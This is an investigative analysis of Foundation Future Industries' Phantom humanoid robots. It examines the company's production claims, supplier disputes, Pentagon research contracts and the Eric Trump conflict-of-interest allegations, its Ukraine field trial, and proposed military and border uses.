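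Even this plan is provisional. In its 7 December release, Foundation Future Industries said its engineers were working on "the production and deployment roadmap" but did not mention a factory, output or deliveries. Richie Mathews, one of two new directors, still had to finalize the 2027 financial plan with the board, and Foundation was looking for a permanent chief financial officer. Foundation also introduced its Cortex II software with the words "Next comes", so the first MK2s may reach customers before the software is ready. A $150 million investment that could pay for production had not closed when Antipov wrote.

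### How many Phantoms exist

Foundation has not published an independently verified count of its robots. The best figure is Pathak's forecast of just over 40 by the end of 2025. Public reports account for only a handful: the two in the car plant, the two sent to Ukraine and the demonstration robots that journalists have seen. Pathak said in November 2025 that another 10 to 15 would ship soon, and others may well be working for customers who prefer not to be named.

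Foundation told Reuters that MK1 robots had helped to build more than 24,000 cars in 2025. If true, this is better evidence that the robots worked steadily than that there were many of them. A busy car plant finishes about one car a minute, so 24,000 cars pass a single workstation in 400 hours, or about 17 days at three shifts a day. Pathak told Koetsier that his two robots worked three shifts a day in one small production cell, plugged into the mains. Two robots could easily have handled a part for every one of those cars.

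### The Baro Studio order

A dispute with a supplier gives a more concrete idea of Foundation's scale. In 2025 Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan to produce 100 robots, according to Focal News. Koetsier mentioned the same number of robots as the original target for 2025, so Foundation had evidently ordered parts for at least the first step of its schedule.

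The order works out at $22,000 per robot. This is a minimum for the cost of an MK1, since it leaves out assembly and anything Foundation made itself or bought elsewhere. Baro's components alone cost more than the $20,000 Foundation eventually hopes to spend on a whole robot. At the same price, its components for 50,000 robots would have cost $1.1 billion.

In August 2026 Baro sued Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, or 57% of the order's value. A judge has since ruled in the case, but the outcome is unconfirmed, so the $1.25 million is best treated as the supplier's claim.

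If the suit covers only this order and includes no interest or legal costs, Foundation had already paid about $950,000. That would buy components for 43 robots, close to the number that Pathak expected to finish in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because suppliers often deliver parts before the customer pays for them. Still, both figures suggest that Foundation was building dozens of robots when it announced its plan to build 50,000.

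The dispute could also affect the next robot. LeBlanc's lawsuit alleges that Foundation owes around $7 million to vendors and creditors. Foundation says it is confident in its defence, and Mathews says part of his job is "building confidence with our partners, vendors, and suppliers". Unpaid suppliers usually want cash in advance for the next order. At Baro's old price, $7 million would buy components for about 320 robots, roughly the number in the first batch of MK2s.

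### How many robots other companies make

Foundation's target would have been enormous even for the market leaders. Humanoid makers worldwide shipped more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. These figures are from the market analyst Counterpoint Research, as reported by HumanoidMegaHub's *The Intelligence Platform for Humanoid Robotics*, an industry news site. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, near the bottom of Goldman Sachs's forecast of 50,000 to 100,000, which The Next Web cited earlier in the year.

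Foundation was therefore planning to build almost as many humanoid robots by the end of 2027 as all companies worldwide are likely to ship in 2026. Its 2026 target of 10,000 would have been nearly a fifth of that year's world total.

AgiBot, a Chinese company, is the largest maker. Counterpoint puts its share of shipments at 43% in the first half of 2026 and 28.8% in the third quarter. Based on total shipments, that is about 9,500 robots in the first half and 4,600 in the third quarter, or roughly 14,000 in nine months. AgiBot shipped about 1,550 robots a month, while Foundation would have needed more than 3,300 a month in 2027. Foundation planned about 5,000 robots for the third quarter of 2026, which would have put it ahead of AgiBot within two years of building its first working upper body.

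AgiBot's output proves that a specialist company can build humanoids by the thousand. But most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots in theme parks, shops and public venues. A robot can greet visitors without lifting anything heavy or surviving a fall onto concrete, so those sales are weak evidence of demand for a machine like the Phantom.

Large carmakers are moving more slowly than Foundation planned to. Tesla is converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects to build a useful Optimus at scale in the last quarter of 2027 but has not said how many (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). Foundation was supposed to finish its 50,000th robot by the end of that quarter. XPeng has delayed the release of its IRON humanoid from the end of 2026 to the second quarter of 2027.

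Military ground robots are a closer comparison for the Phantoms meant for armies. ARX Robotics, a European company whose unmanned vehicles scout and carry supplies, is expanding production to 1,800 a year at a new British plant, according to The Next Web. Even the few thousand Phantoms that Foundation now hopes to build would exceed that number, and a Phantom is much more complicated than ARX's vehicles, which don't have to balance on two legs or use hands.

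## The Pentagon contracts and Eric Trump's role

Foundation has several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, reportedly worth $24 million in total. None is known to be an order for robots. All the contracts WIRED could trace came to Foundation through its purchase of Boardwalk Robotics or through a research institute in Florida.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has called the contracts corruption because Eric Trump, a son of the president, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. No public evidence shows that he helped Foundation win them. But outsiders don't know when most of the money came, so they can't tell how much of it came before he had a stake in the company.

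### How SBIR funding works

At least some of the contracts come from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that reserves part of the government's research budget for small firms. In Phase I, a firm studies whether its idea is feasible. In Phase II, it develops and tests a prototype. In Phase III, it turns the result into something the government or private customers can use.

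Firms compete for modest sums in the first two phases. The U.S. Army's *Army awards nearly $9M to small businesses* describes one round for AI and autonomy in which Phase I contracts were worth up to $250,000 and prototype contracts up to $1.7 million. Normally only a firm that has won a Phase I award can apply for Phase II, according to HigherGov's *Safe Falling and Failing For Humanoid Robots* (2026), a listing of an Air Force call for proposals. The Air Force opened that call in June 2026, so it was still paying for basic research into how a humanoid should fall.

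Phase III covers work that derives from, extends or completes an earlier SBIR project, using money from outside the SBIR programme. Because the firm already competed for the earlier project, an agency can give it a Phase III contract of any size without a new competition. A company that takes over the original winner's contracts can inherit this eligibility. Foundation probably became eligible this way through Boardwalk, which had several SBIR awards.

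Time's *March of the Machines* reported that Foundation's contracts included a Phase III award, "effectively making it an approved military vendor". That description makes the award sound broader than it is, because a Phase III contract pays for a particular job and doesn't oblige any of the armed services to buy more. Asylon Robotics, for example, received $2.34 million to automate the inspection of Air Force aircraft. That contract followed a technology showcase with six finalists, as described in SBCC's *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection Modernization* (2026).

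Even a large Phase III contract may start with almost no money. The Air Force awarded Firestorm Labs, a San Diego drone maker, a noncompetitive Phase III contract for up to $100 million in orders by the end of 2031, but it committed only $5,000 at signing, according to EnvZone.

### What the $24 million consists of

In March 2026 Time reported that Foundation had "research contracts worth a combined $24 million". Other outlets soon reported this total as a single new deal. On 3 April Semafor wrote that Foundation had "recently inked a $24 million deal with the Pentagon", and three weeks later Fox Business called it a contract the company had "recently secured".

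When WIRED asked for details that summer, Foundation described five contracts, two inherited from Boardwalk and three that came through the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), the Florida laboratory where Robert Griffin works. WIRED concluded that Foundation did not appear to have won any new government money on its own. In November Wilkins likewise attributed the $24 million to the Boardwalk purchase.

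IHMC and Boardwalk had long worked together. *Meet 'Alex'* (Curry, 2026) still described Boardwalk as IHMC's commercial partner in April 2026, two years after Foundation was founded. A contract "through IHMC" probably means IHMC holds the main agreement and pays Foundation for part of the work, although WIRED did not specify the arrangement.

Public award databases include two of Boardwalk's early SBIR projects, *SupplyBot* and *Handler*. The table lists them alongside the contracts journalists have reported. NASA is a civilian agency, so its award can't be part of the Pentagon total.

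| Award | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, SBIR Phase I, to Boardwalk | $111,359 | October 2020 to October 2021 | A humanoid to resupply soldiers where ground vehicles can't go | *SupplyBot* |
| NASA, SBIR Phase I, to Boardwalk | $156,499 | 2023 | Software to recognize objects and plan how to grasp them | *Handler* |
| Air Force, SBIR, to Boardwalk | About $1.8 million | Before Foundation bought Boardwalk | Not reported | The Next Web |
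| Another contract inherited from Boardwalk | Not reported | Before Foundation bought Boardwalk | Not reported | WIRED |
| Three contracts through IHMC | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | WIRED |

The Air Force award is presumably one of the two contracts Foundation told WIRED it had inherited. SupplyBot is unlikely to be the other, because it ended about three years before the purchase.

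The Army and Air Force awards with known amounts come to about $1.9 million, or 8% of the reported total, which leaves roughly $22 million unexplained. Ordinary SBIR awards could hardly account for the rest, since even five prototype contracts of $1.8 million each would total only $9 million.

One or more of the five contracts may therefore be much larger, most likely the Phase III award. The $24 million may also include money Foundation will never receive. The total might count contract ceilings, as in Firestorm's case, or the full value of IHMC projects in which Foundation does only part of the work. A list of contract numbers, with the amount the government has committed under each, would resolve this.

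The sum is small for a weapons programme, whatever the exact figure. The Next Web compares it with the $20 billion, ten-year Army contract that the defence company Anduril won in March 2026.

### Why the press gives three totals

Before the $24 million figure appeared, other outlets published lower ones. De Boer's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* put Foundation's defence contracts at $10 million, apparently in 2025. In late February 2026, eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* reported "at least $18 million", based on federal contracting data that the television station NBC Bay Area had reviewed. eWeek said the contracts covered research, logistics and equipment manufacturing.

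The $18 million and $24 million figures don't necessarily conflict. NBC's figure was a minimum, and the Defense Department publishes its contract data after a delay of about 90 days. Reporters searching for Foundation's name could also have missed work it did under an IHMC contract. The rise from $10 million is harder to interpret because it could reflect new awards, extra money under old ones or a different way of counting.

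Foundation's statements in late 2025 suggest that it had not yet sold the Pentagon a robot programme of its own. Company officials told Miller that November about "ongoing discussions with the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. Around the same time, NewsNation reported that Foundation was "actively seeking contracts" there. Both descriptions fit a company that had inherited research projects and was still looking for its first direct customer in the armed forces.

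### The planned breaching trials

The most specific military use Foundation has announced is breaching, or forcing entry to a building or position that may be defended. Time reported in March 2026 that the company was due to begin tests with the Marine Corps "methods of entry" course. Phantoms would learn to put explosives on doors so troops could stay farther away.

The danger to soldiers is a good reason to try door-entry robots. The anonymous engineer who told WIRED that they were nearly ready cited Fallujah, Iraq, where US troops searched door to door for several thousand insurgents hidden among 10,000 buildings.

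A robot would have to carry the charge to the door, attach it in the right place and move away before a person detonated it. Door charges usually weigh far less than 20 kg, so even the MK1 should be able to carry one. Attaching it would be harder because the MK1's hands are weak. A fall would be a more serious problem, because a soldier might have to approach a robot lying beside a live explosive.

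The trials would also have to compare the Phantom with simpler machines. Tracked bomb-disposal robots can already carry and place small charges. A humanoid would be worth its extra cost only if it could reach doors that tracked robots can't, such as those at the top of a steep or cluttered staircase.

Placing a charge during a training course is a much narrower task than Fox Business suggested when it described Phantoms as "designed to breach enemy sites". The course may not have started. In mid-2026 eWeek reported that Foundation hoped to begin testing with the US military within 12 to 18 months, or between mid-2027 and the end of that year. Either the Marine trials had slipped, then, or the company did not count them as testing with the military.

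A Pentagon spokesman told Time only that it "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes", according to the text that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, and the Pentagon has not promised to buy the Phantom if the tests go well. Its interest in humanoids is much older than Foundation. WIRED notes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded humanoid contests between 2012 and 2015, and that the Army now has a programme called xTechHumanoids.

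### Eric Trump's position at Foundation

Eric Trump is executive vice president of the Trump Organization, his family's property and hotel company. Time reported in March 2026 that he had invested in Foundation and was its newly appointed chief strategic adviser. According to eWeek, a Foundation spokesperson later told CNBC that Trump had invested before becoming an adviser. The date and size of his investment are not publicly known.

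The investment seems to have been at least partly indirect. In the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (August 2026), four Democrats in Congress wrote that the investment company American Ventures backs Foundation, and that Eric Trump and his brother Donald Trump Jr. are both investors in American Ventures. American Ventures is the venture capital arm of Dominari Holdings, an investment bank based in Trump Tower, according to *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

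Eric Trump's known work for Foundation is mostly promotion. On 23 April 2026 he and Pathak appeared on Fox Business's *Mornings with Maria*, where the host promoted the $24 million contract. Eric Trump praised robots that "fist-bump you" and follow commands, and predicted that they would change industry, the military and hospitality.

Eric Trump has few qualifications for the post. A letter by Representative Robert Garcia of California (Garcia, 2026) quotes him describing himself on the programme as "coming from hospitality". But Pathak told WIRED that Trump "actually is an engineer at heart" and does a lot of milling at home.

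### The charge of corruption

Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, responded to the broadcast by asking, "Is the Pentagon just a cash machine for Trump's kids now?" and said it looked like "corruption in plain sight". Both quotes appear in The Standing's *Pentagon awards $24M humanoid-robot contract to Foundation Future Industries*, an entry in an archive of alleged abuses of office.

On 8 May, Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In his letter, he named 12 companies with ties to the Trump family, including Foundation, and asked whether the department had followed its ethics and procurement rules in each case.

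The Pentagon had told Congress that it controls conflicts of interest by reviewing its employees' financial disclosure forms. Garcia also pointed out that these reviews can reveal that an official owns shares in a contractor, but not that an official with no shares is favouring a company to please the president. Eric Trump doesn't file one of these forms because he holds no federal post.

Garcia joined Warren and two other Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth, in a second request on 4 August. By then the Washington Post had counted $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans to 15 companies in which funds tied to the president's sons had invested. Foundation's $24 million would be less than 1% of that. The lawmakers asked the inspector general to identify every Pentagon award since January 2025 to a company affiliated with the family, and to check whether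 officials had broken rules or shared non-public information with investors.

Both letters make the timing look more suspicious than it was, because they give the impression that the Pentagon hired Foundation after Eric Trump became its adviser. Garcia treated the $24 million as a single contract that the administration had just awarded. The August letter dates the contracts to April 2026, but Time had already reported them in March. April was the month of the Fox appearance.

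### The replies

Foundation told CNBC that Eric Trump shared its goal of strengthening American manufacturing. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed replies from the Pentagon and the White House about the whole group of companies. Joel Valdez, the acting Pentagon press secretary, said that "No company receives preferential treatment." The White House said there were "no conflicts of interest" and dismissed the accusations as a tired narrative.

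Kimberly Benza, a spokesperson for the Trump Organization, said the brothers were "passive, minority investors" who had no part in the companies' strategic decisions or in the award of any government contract. But Eric Trump promotes Foundation on television, which is hardly passive, and as its chief strategy adviser he would normally have some part in strategy. Nothing public contradicts the claim that he has no role in government contracts.

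The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* argues that the dispute is mostly about whether a president's son should promote defence work that his father's administration funds. Eric Trump did promote such work. The dates of the contracts can partly settle whether he also helped to win them.

### Which contracts came first

Foundation inherited two Pentagon contracts when it bought Boardwalk in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Army was paying Boardwalk to develop a humanoid as early as 2020, before Foundation existed. Eric Trump's role at Foundation therefore can't explain why Boardwalk won this work, although the Pentagon could have added money to the contracts later.

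NBC Bay Area had found at least $18 million in contracts, three-quarters of the eventual total, by late February 2026, before Time revealed Eric Trump's involvement in March. This is strong evidence that the contracts were not a response to his television appearance, and fairly strong evidence that they were not a response to his appointment as adviser.

But Eric Trump was an investor first, and he stood to gain from the contracts as soon as he held shares. If he invested in 2025 and the rise from $10 million to $24 million was new money, as much as $14 million could have arrived while he had a financial interest and his father was president. If the rise came only from better counting, almost all of the money could predate his investment. The dates of the three IHMC contracts, and of any later additions to the five, would show which explanation is more accurate.

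### Is there evidence that he intervened?

The Post reported that no evidence had surfaced of either brother using political connections inappropriately for his companies, and that such advocacy is legal in any case. The Standing, which is critical of the arrangement, chose not to list it as a procurement irregularity because no public reporting claimed that officials had bypassed competition or steered a contract to the firm.

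The lack of a reported irregularity is only mildly reassuring. Agencies may award Phase III contracts without competition, so an official could favour Foundation over a rival without breaking a procurement rule. The inspector general would have to examine both why officials chose the company and whether they followed procedure.

Vulcan Elements, a rare-earth company in which Donald Trump Jr.'s firm had invested, received a $620 million Pentagon loan. ProPublica reported that Peter Navarro, a senior White House official, had intervened on its behalf. No comparable report exists about Foundation. Its contracts came through a small robotics firm and a research institute, which is a plausible innocent explanation for how it got them.

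An official might also favour a company without being asked. The August letter quotes an expert who thought it "completely reasonable" for federal decision-makers to believe that acting against the family's financial interest is dangerous. Such favouritism would be very hard to prove from the record of a single contract. It would be easier to see by comparing how the Pentagon treated Foundation and similar robot makers with no ties to the family.

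That concern applies more to future contracts than to the existing $24 million. If the Marine trials go ahead, officials will have to decide whether the Phantom is good enough to buy in quantity, knowing that the president's son profits if they do.

Congress has considered tighter rules in the defence bill for 2027, but they would probably not cover such a decision. One proposal would impose a code of conduct on staff at the Pentagon's investment arms, such as its Office of Strategic Capital. Another would stop that office from buying shares in companies in which the president's family has a stake. Foundation's known Pentagon funding comes from research contracts, which neither proposal addresses.

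## The trial of two robots in Ukraine

Foundation sent two Phantom MK1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026. They most likely carried supplies into a building during a closed demonstration. There is no good evidence that they worked on the front line or fired a weapon. Nearly all public information about the trial comes from Pathak and LeBlanc. Foundation hasn't named the place, the dates or the people who received the robots, and no Ukrainian official or unit appears to have publicly confirmed the trial.

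### What the robots did

Time first reported the trial in March, in an article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted. According to the article, the robots had gone "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support". Pathak described a more modest role in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*. He said the robots took part in a closed pilot at an undisclosed location, where their only task was "supply pickup". Foundation wanted to show that a two-legged robot could "carry supplies from outside to inside and avoid a soldier getting shot at". He said he didn't want to "overstate" the pilot.

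The supply demonstration is the better supported version. Pathak described it on the record, and a chief executive looking for customers has little reason to understate a trial. He gave CNBC a similar account, which eWeek relayed in June. Time described why Foundation sent the robots, but they may have ended up doing something else.

In July, Pathak told Euronews that the robots had also tested reconnaissance, including mapping the insides of buildings, according to Politis. This is believable because mapping a room mainly requires a robot to walk and point its cameras. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same interview, adds clearing buildings. Clearing normally means searching for enemies and killing or capturing them, which is far harder than mapping. Politis doesn't mention clearing, so it may be a loose paraphrase.

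It is also unclear whether the trial involved weapons. In June the BBC reported, in *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* (on Hiru News), that the Ukrainian military was testing two Phantoms and that, according to Pathak, the tests included weaponisation. But a month later Pathak told Euronews he expected to begin weapons tests "as early as next year", and in November InternetUA described the robots' tasks in Ukraine as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. Perhaps Foundation had planned weapons tests for Ukraine but had not started them. The MK1 that the BBC saw had no proper wrists, which would have made aiming a rifle very difficult.

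RBC-Ukraine's report that the robots mainly delivered ammunition and supplies to positions under fire is probably an exaggeration. It credits Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, but Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* mentions only logistical tasks "in dangerous areas", and cites CNBC for that.

### Where it happened and who has confirmed it

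Foundation calls the trial the first known use of humanoid robots in an active combat theatre. If the theatre is the whole of Ukraine, the claim could be true even if the robots were used only inside a warehouse in Kyiv. "You can hear bombs go off," Pathak told Business Insider about Foundation's visit, but Russia also strikes cities hundreds of kilometres behind the front, so the quote doesn't show that the robots were near it.

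The length of the trial is uncertain too. Business Insider described a demonstration that had finished, while the BBC wrote in June that testing was continuing. Both could be right if Foundation left the robots with the Ukrainians after the demonstration. Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military* dates the delivery to 13 March, but that is the day Ukrainian media picked up Time's story, and Time dated the shipment to February.

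Pathak told CNBC that the US government had supported the tests and that Foundation had conducted them with Ukrainian officials, whom he didn't name. Ukrainian outlets didn't name them either. *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions*, from the national news agency Ukrinform, and Levytska's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, in the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, both relied on Time. A dozen articles about the trial may therefore have only one source, the company.

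Officials may be silent because naming a unit or test site would help Russia attack it. The trial very probably took place, but no independent source has checked how well the robots did.

A remark by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, suggests the Phantoms did not achieve much in combat. In September 2026 he called for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, according to the analyst Jacob Parakilas in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (2026). Fedorov evidently thought no humanoid had yet produced one, seven months after the two robots arrived. But he may have meant an attack on the enemy, in which case a successful delivery wouldn't have counted.

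### What Foundation says it learned

Foundation has published no results from the trial beyond general statements. Pathak said the demonstration proved that robots could handle supply pickups, and that there was "significant interest based on what has been communicated" to the company. He gave no figures for trips, distances, loads or falls.

Foundation also has not said whether a person was controlling the robots. If an operator with a headset guided each one through the door, the trial tested its legs, arms and radio link, but not the autonomy software that is supposed to make 50,000 robots practical.

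The company has been more open about the MK1's limits, which include its payload, battery life and lack of waterproofing. The robot usually carries 20 kg, the weight of about 20 litres of water, which is enough for five soldiers for a day at four litres each. Pathak also told Business Insider that a robot soldier would have to withstand dust and shock, and that the big engineering challenge was building a dexterous hand that is reliable and not too heavy or expensive. InternetUA adds that a robot in the field must be able to get up by itself after a fall.

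Foundation says the Ukrainian trials pushed it to redesign the robot, but much of the redesign must have started earlier. By mid-March, Time had already listed waterproofing, larger batteries and a bigger payload for the MK2, and a company could hardly have planned all this in the few weeks after a February trial. By June, the promised features included two that Time had not listed, getting up after a fall and greater resistance to impact, so these are the most likely lessons from Ukraine.

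Pathak planned to send the improved robots to Ukraine in 2026, according to Militarnyi, but Foundation has not announced a delivery. A second trial would be much more informative if the Ukrainian unit that ran it published even a one-page summary.

### The ground robots Ukraine already uses

Ukraine has far more experience with ground robots that look like small carts or tanks. A person steers most of them remotely by video. Parakilas writes that they began by carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, and now also carry out some attacks. Time reported that three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed ground robot in late January 2026.

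According to a news aggregator's summary of the Phantom trial, there were 7,495 ground-robot operations in January 2026, or about 240 a day. The original source of this figure is unconfirmed, so it is only a rough guide to scale. Even if the true number were half as high, Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots would have done more work in an hour than Foundation has described the Phantoms doing in the whole trial.

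LeBlanc came home impressed. He told Time that Ukraine was "a complete robot war", with robots as the main fighters and people supporting them, the reverse of what he had known in Afghanistan. He took this as support for building humanoid soldiers. However, the robots he saw fighting were drones and vehicles. Their success shows that armies want unmanned machines, but it doesn't show that those machines need legs.

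### Where legs and hands would help

The case for a humanoid is strongest inside buildings. Politis' *Robot Soldiers?* lists climbing stairs, opening doors and using tools among a humanoid's advantages. A wheel has trouble with any vertical step higher than its radius, and a typical stair is about 18 cm high. A vehicle needs wheels well over 36 cm across to climb it, or tracks long enough to bridge several steps, but a tracked vehicle of that length may be too long to turn on a landing. A legged robot needs only a place to put each foot, and it can step over rubble that would trap a small vehicle.

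Ukrainian troops at the front live in dug-in positions and risk a drone attack every time they leave. LeBlanc also argues that a robot able to fetch supplies or look around outside would spare them the most dangerous part of the day. He says it could enter places that flying drones can't reach, such as low bunkers. But a robot 1.75 m tall has to stoop under a low roof, and stooping with a load strains its hips and knees far more than walking upright.

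LeBlanc has a company to promote, but some people with less at stake also see a use for humanoids. Griffin, of IHMC, told the BBC that they could reduce the risk to soldiers, but he doubts that they are ready. He said people assume that a robot with a human form has human abilities, but these systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet".

Fankhauser, the robot seller who spoke to the BBC, considers even opening doors beyond today's commercial humanoids. In principle, a humanoid could open any door that a soldier can, because door handles suit hands. A tracked robot with a simple arm can already open some doors. Until the Phantom's hands improve, its advantage over a tracked robot inside buildings comes mostly from its legs.

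LeBlanc also argues that a humanoid could confuse enemy surveillance because it gives off heat much like a person's. This is plausible, since a walking robot and a walking soldier both produce several hundred watts. But Russian drone pilots hunt soldiers, so a robot that looks like a soldier on a thermal camera will attract attacks. That is useful for a cheap decoy but a serious drawback for an expensive machine carrying supplies.

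### Why wheels usually win

Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots still have major advantages over two-legged ones: they are cheaper, simpler, harder for an enemy to see and perhaps more likely to survive. A knee-high or waist-high cargo robot can hide behind a low bank or in tall grass, while a Phantom walks upright in full view and would need about ten minutes to cover a kilometre even at top speed. Fankhauser told the BBC that four-legged robots cross rough ground faster and more efficiently than humanoids.

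Falls make long walks especially risky. A vehicle that loses power stops, but a humanoid falls over, and the MK1 can't get up again. If the robot had a 2% chance of falling in every 100 metres of rough ground, it would fall on about 18% of one-kilometre trips but only 0.4% of 20-metre trips. During Time's visit to Foundation's headquarters, a Phantom collapsed more than once on an indoor floor.

Prahlad Vadakkepat, a robotics researcher at the National University of Singapore, worries that a falling humanoid could hurt people nearby. He told Time that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting the child, and asked whether a humanoid would. A falling robot could also hurt soldiers in a dugout. An 80 kg robot that topples from standing releases about as much energy as a 20 kg weight dropped from three metres.

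Cost matters most because armies lose so many of these machines. The average cost of losses per kilogram delivered is the robot's price times its chance of being lost on a trip, divided by its load. The table uses an assumed 5% chance of loss per trip for each robot. The MK1's $150,000 price comes from Militarnyi, and the wheeled carrier is hypothetical.

| Robot | Price | Load | Average loss per trip | Average loss per kg delivered |
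|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom MK1 | $150,000 | 20 kg | $7,500 | $375 |
| Phantom MK2, if it met Foundation's long-term cost goal | $20,000 | 90 kg | $1,000 | $11 |
| Wheeled carrier (example) | $15,000 | 200 kg | $750 | $4 |

On these assumptions, losses cost 100 times as much per kilogram with the MK1 as with the wheeled carrier. To break even, an MK1 would have to survive about 2,000 trips on average, against 20 for the carrier. There is no reason to expect that of a taller, slower robot. The MK2 would come much closer, but only if it met that cost goal.

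Vehicles have an even clearer advantage in evacuating the wounded, since a low platform can carry a casualty lying down. Foundation lists casualty recovery among the Phantom's possible jobs, but an MK1 can't lift an adult. The MK2's 90 kg limit would barely cover a man of average weight in body armour, and the robot would have to hold him close to its chest while keeping its balance.

A humanoid might still be useful for the last few metres. A wheeled robot could bring several crates to the entrance of a building, and a Phantom waiting inside could come out and carry them in one at a time. The Phantom would avoid the long walk across open ground, and a soldier would no longer have to step outside to unload. Pathak says the trial tested something close to this.

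But such a robot would have a much smaller market than a general-purpose soldier. It would also compete with cheap carriers that tip their load through a doorway or down a ramp. Foundation could test the idea fairly by having both kinds of robot supply the same position for a month and counting deliveries, losses and the times a soldier had to go outside.

### Brave1's grants for humanoids

Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, plans a grant competition to fund early development of humanoid robots. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, announced the competition at the start of July 2026. The aim is to use as many robots as possible at the front and reduce the risk to soldiers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* calls Ukraine the first state to treat such robots as a separate category of defence procurement, though its headline adds that "wheels still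 win" on Ukraine's battlefield.

The available grants are small. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*, promised more than 100 million hryvnias for a group of coming competitions. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* converts the total to over $2.4 million. Humanoids share that money with at least four other priorities: laser air defence, radars, aerial buggies and ways to stop glide bombs. If humanoids received a fifth, that would be about $480,000, the price of three MK1s. Brave1 had already paid out $50 million in grants by June.

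The programme does not commit Ukraine to using humanoids in the field soon. According to Humanoid.Guide's *Ukraine funds combat humanoid robots through Brave1 grant*, the announcement named no recipients, amounts or deployment dates. Brave1 seems to be spending a little on a technology that may matter later, which is sensible for a country short of soldiers, even if most humanoid projects fail.

The grants are weak evidence of demand for the Phantom in particular. Hrytseniuk attributed the decision to the rapid development of the humanoid industry in China and the United States, and in the quoted remarks he doesn't mention the trial. The grants are also for robots developed in Ukraine, so they are more likely to create competitors for Foundation than customers. Unlike Foundation, the winners could test each new version with Ukrainian units a few hours' drive from their workshops.

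## Mortar firing, Gaza tunnels and the US border

Three more possible uses for the Phantom came up after the Ukraine trial: serving in a mortar crew, patrolling the US border with Mexico and searching tunnels in Gaza. No government has publicly ordered robots for any of them. The Israeli talks matter most to the production plan because Foundation said they could lead to a sale of up to 1,000 robots. But almost everything known about those talks comes from LeBlanc, whom Foundation dismissed two weeks after he described them.

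### Live mortar firing near Las Vegas

In June 2026 a Phantom reportedly took part in live mortar firing during a demonstration near Las Vegas. It was presumably an MK1, since Foundation didn't unveil the MK2 until November. The robot's exact role is unconfirmed, as is whether a person controlled it remotely.

A mortar is a tube that stands at a steep angle and lobs bombs over hills and walls. One member of the crew aims it by turning handwheels, others carry and prepare the bombs, and a loader drops each bomb into the muzzle. Most infantry mortars have no separate trigger. The bomb slides to the bottom of the tube, strikes a fixed pin and launches, so whoever drops the bomb fires the weapon.

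If the Phantom only carried bombs, the demonstration was another supply task. A bomb for an 81 mm mortar, a common infantry size, weighs about 4 kg, so an MK1 could in principle carry four at once. If the robot dropped a bomb into the tube, it fired a live weapon, though a person could still have chosen the target, aimed the tube and told the robot when to let go.

An MK1 could plausibly load a mortar, but it wouldn't be easy. The bomb fits the tube closely to limit how much gas escapes around it, so the robot has to line it up to within a few millimetres. The MK1 that the BBC saw that same month had weak hands and no proper wrists. Getting clear of the muzzle afterwards should be easier. A bomb takes at least half a second to slide down a 1.2 m tube, and at the top speed Foundation claims for its actuators, a joint could swing an arm through a right angle in roughly 0.2 seconds.

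Noticing when something has gone wrong is harder. In 2013 seven US Marines died at the Hawthorne Army Depot, also in Nevada, when a crew loaded a second bomb while the first was still in the tube. A robot loader could keep a person away from that danger, but one that repeated the loading motion without checking the tube would make such an accident more likely. A remote operator could check the tube through the robot's cameras, so a demonstration with an operator would provide little evidence about whether the Phantom can load safely by itself.

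A month after the demonstration, Pathak was still talking about weapons tests as something for 2027. This suggests that the robot's part was small, since he would be unlikely to say that if a Phantom had already aimed and fired a mortar unaided. A video showing both the robot and any operator would help establish how much the robot did.

The demonstration also does not show that the Pentagon wants robot mortar crews. Foundation has several research contracts worth $24 million in total, and none is known to involve mortars. Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, described that sum as a single, recently signed Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers.

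### The pitch for border surveillance

Picasso (2026) reported for Fox News on 16 August, in *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches*, that Foundation's CEO, Pathak, was offering Phantoms for autonomous surveillance and reconnaissance in the border's rugged terrain. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* reported that Pathak said Foundation had demonstrated its technology to officials of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which is responsible for border security. He also said the company was talking to "almost all national security government bodies" and was "starting to negotiate contracts".

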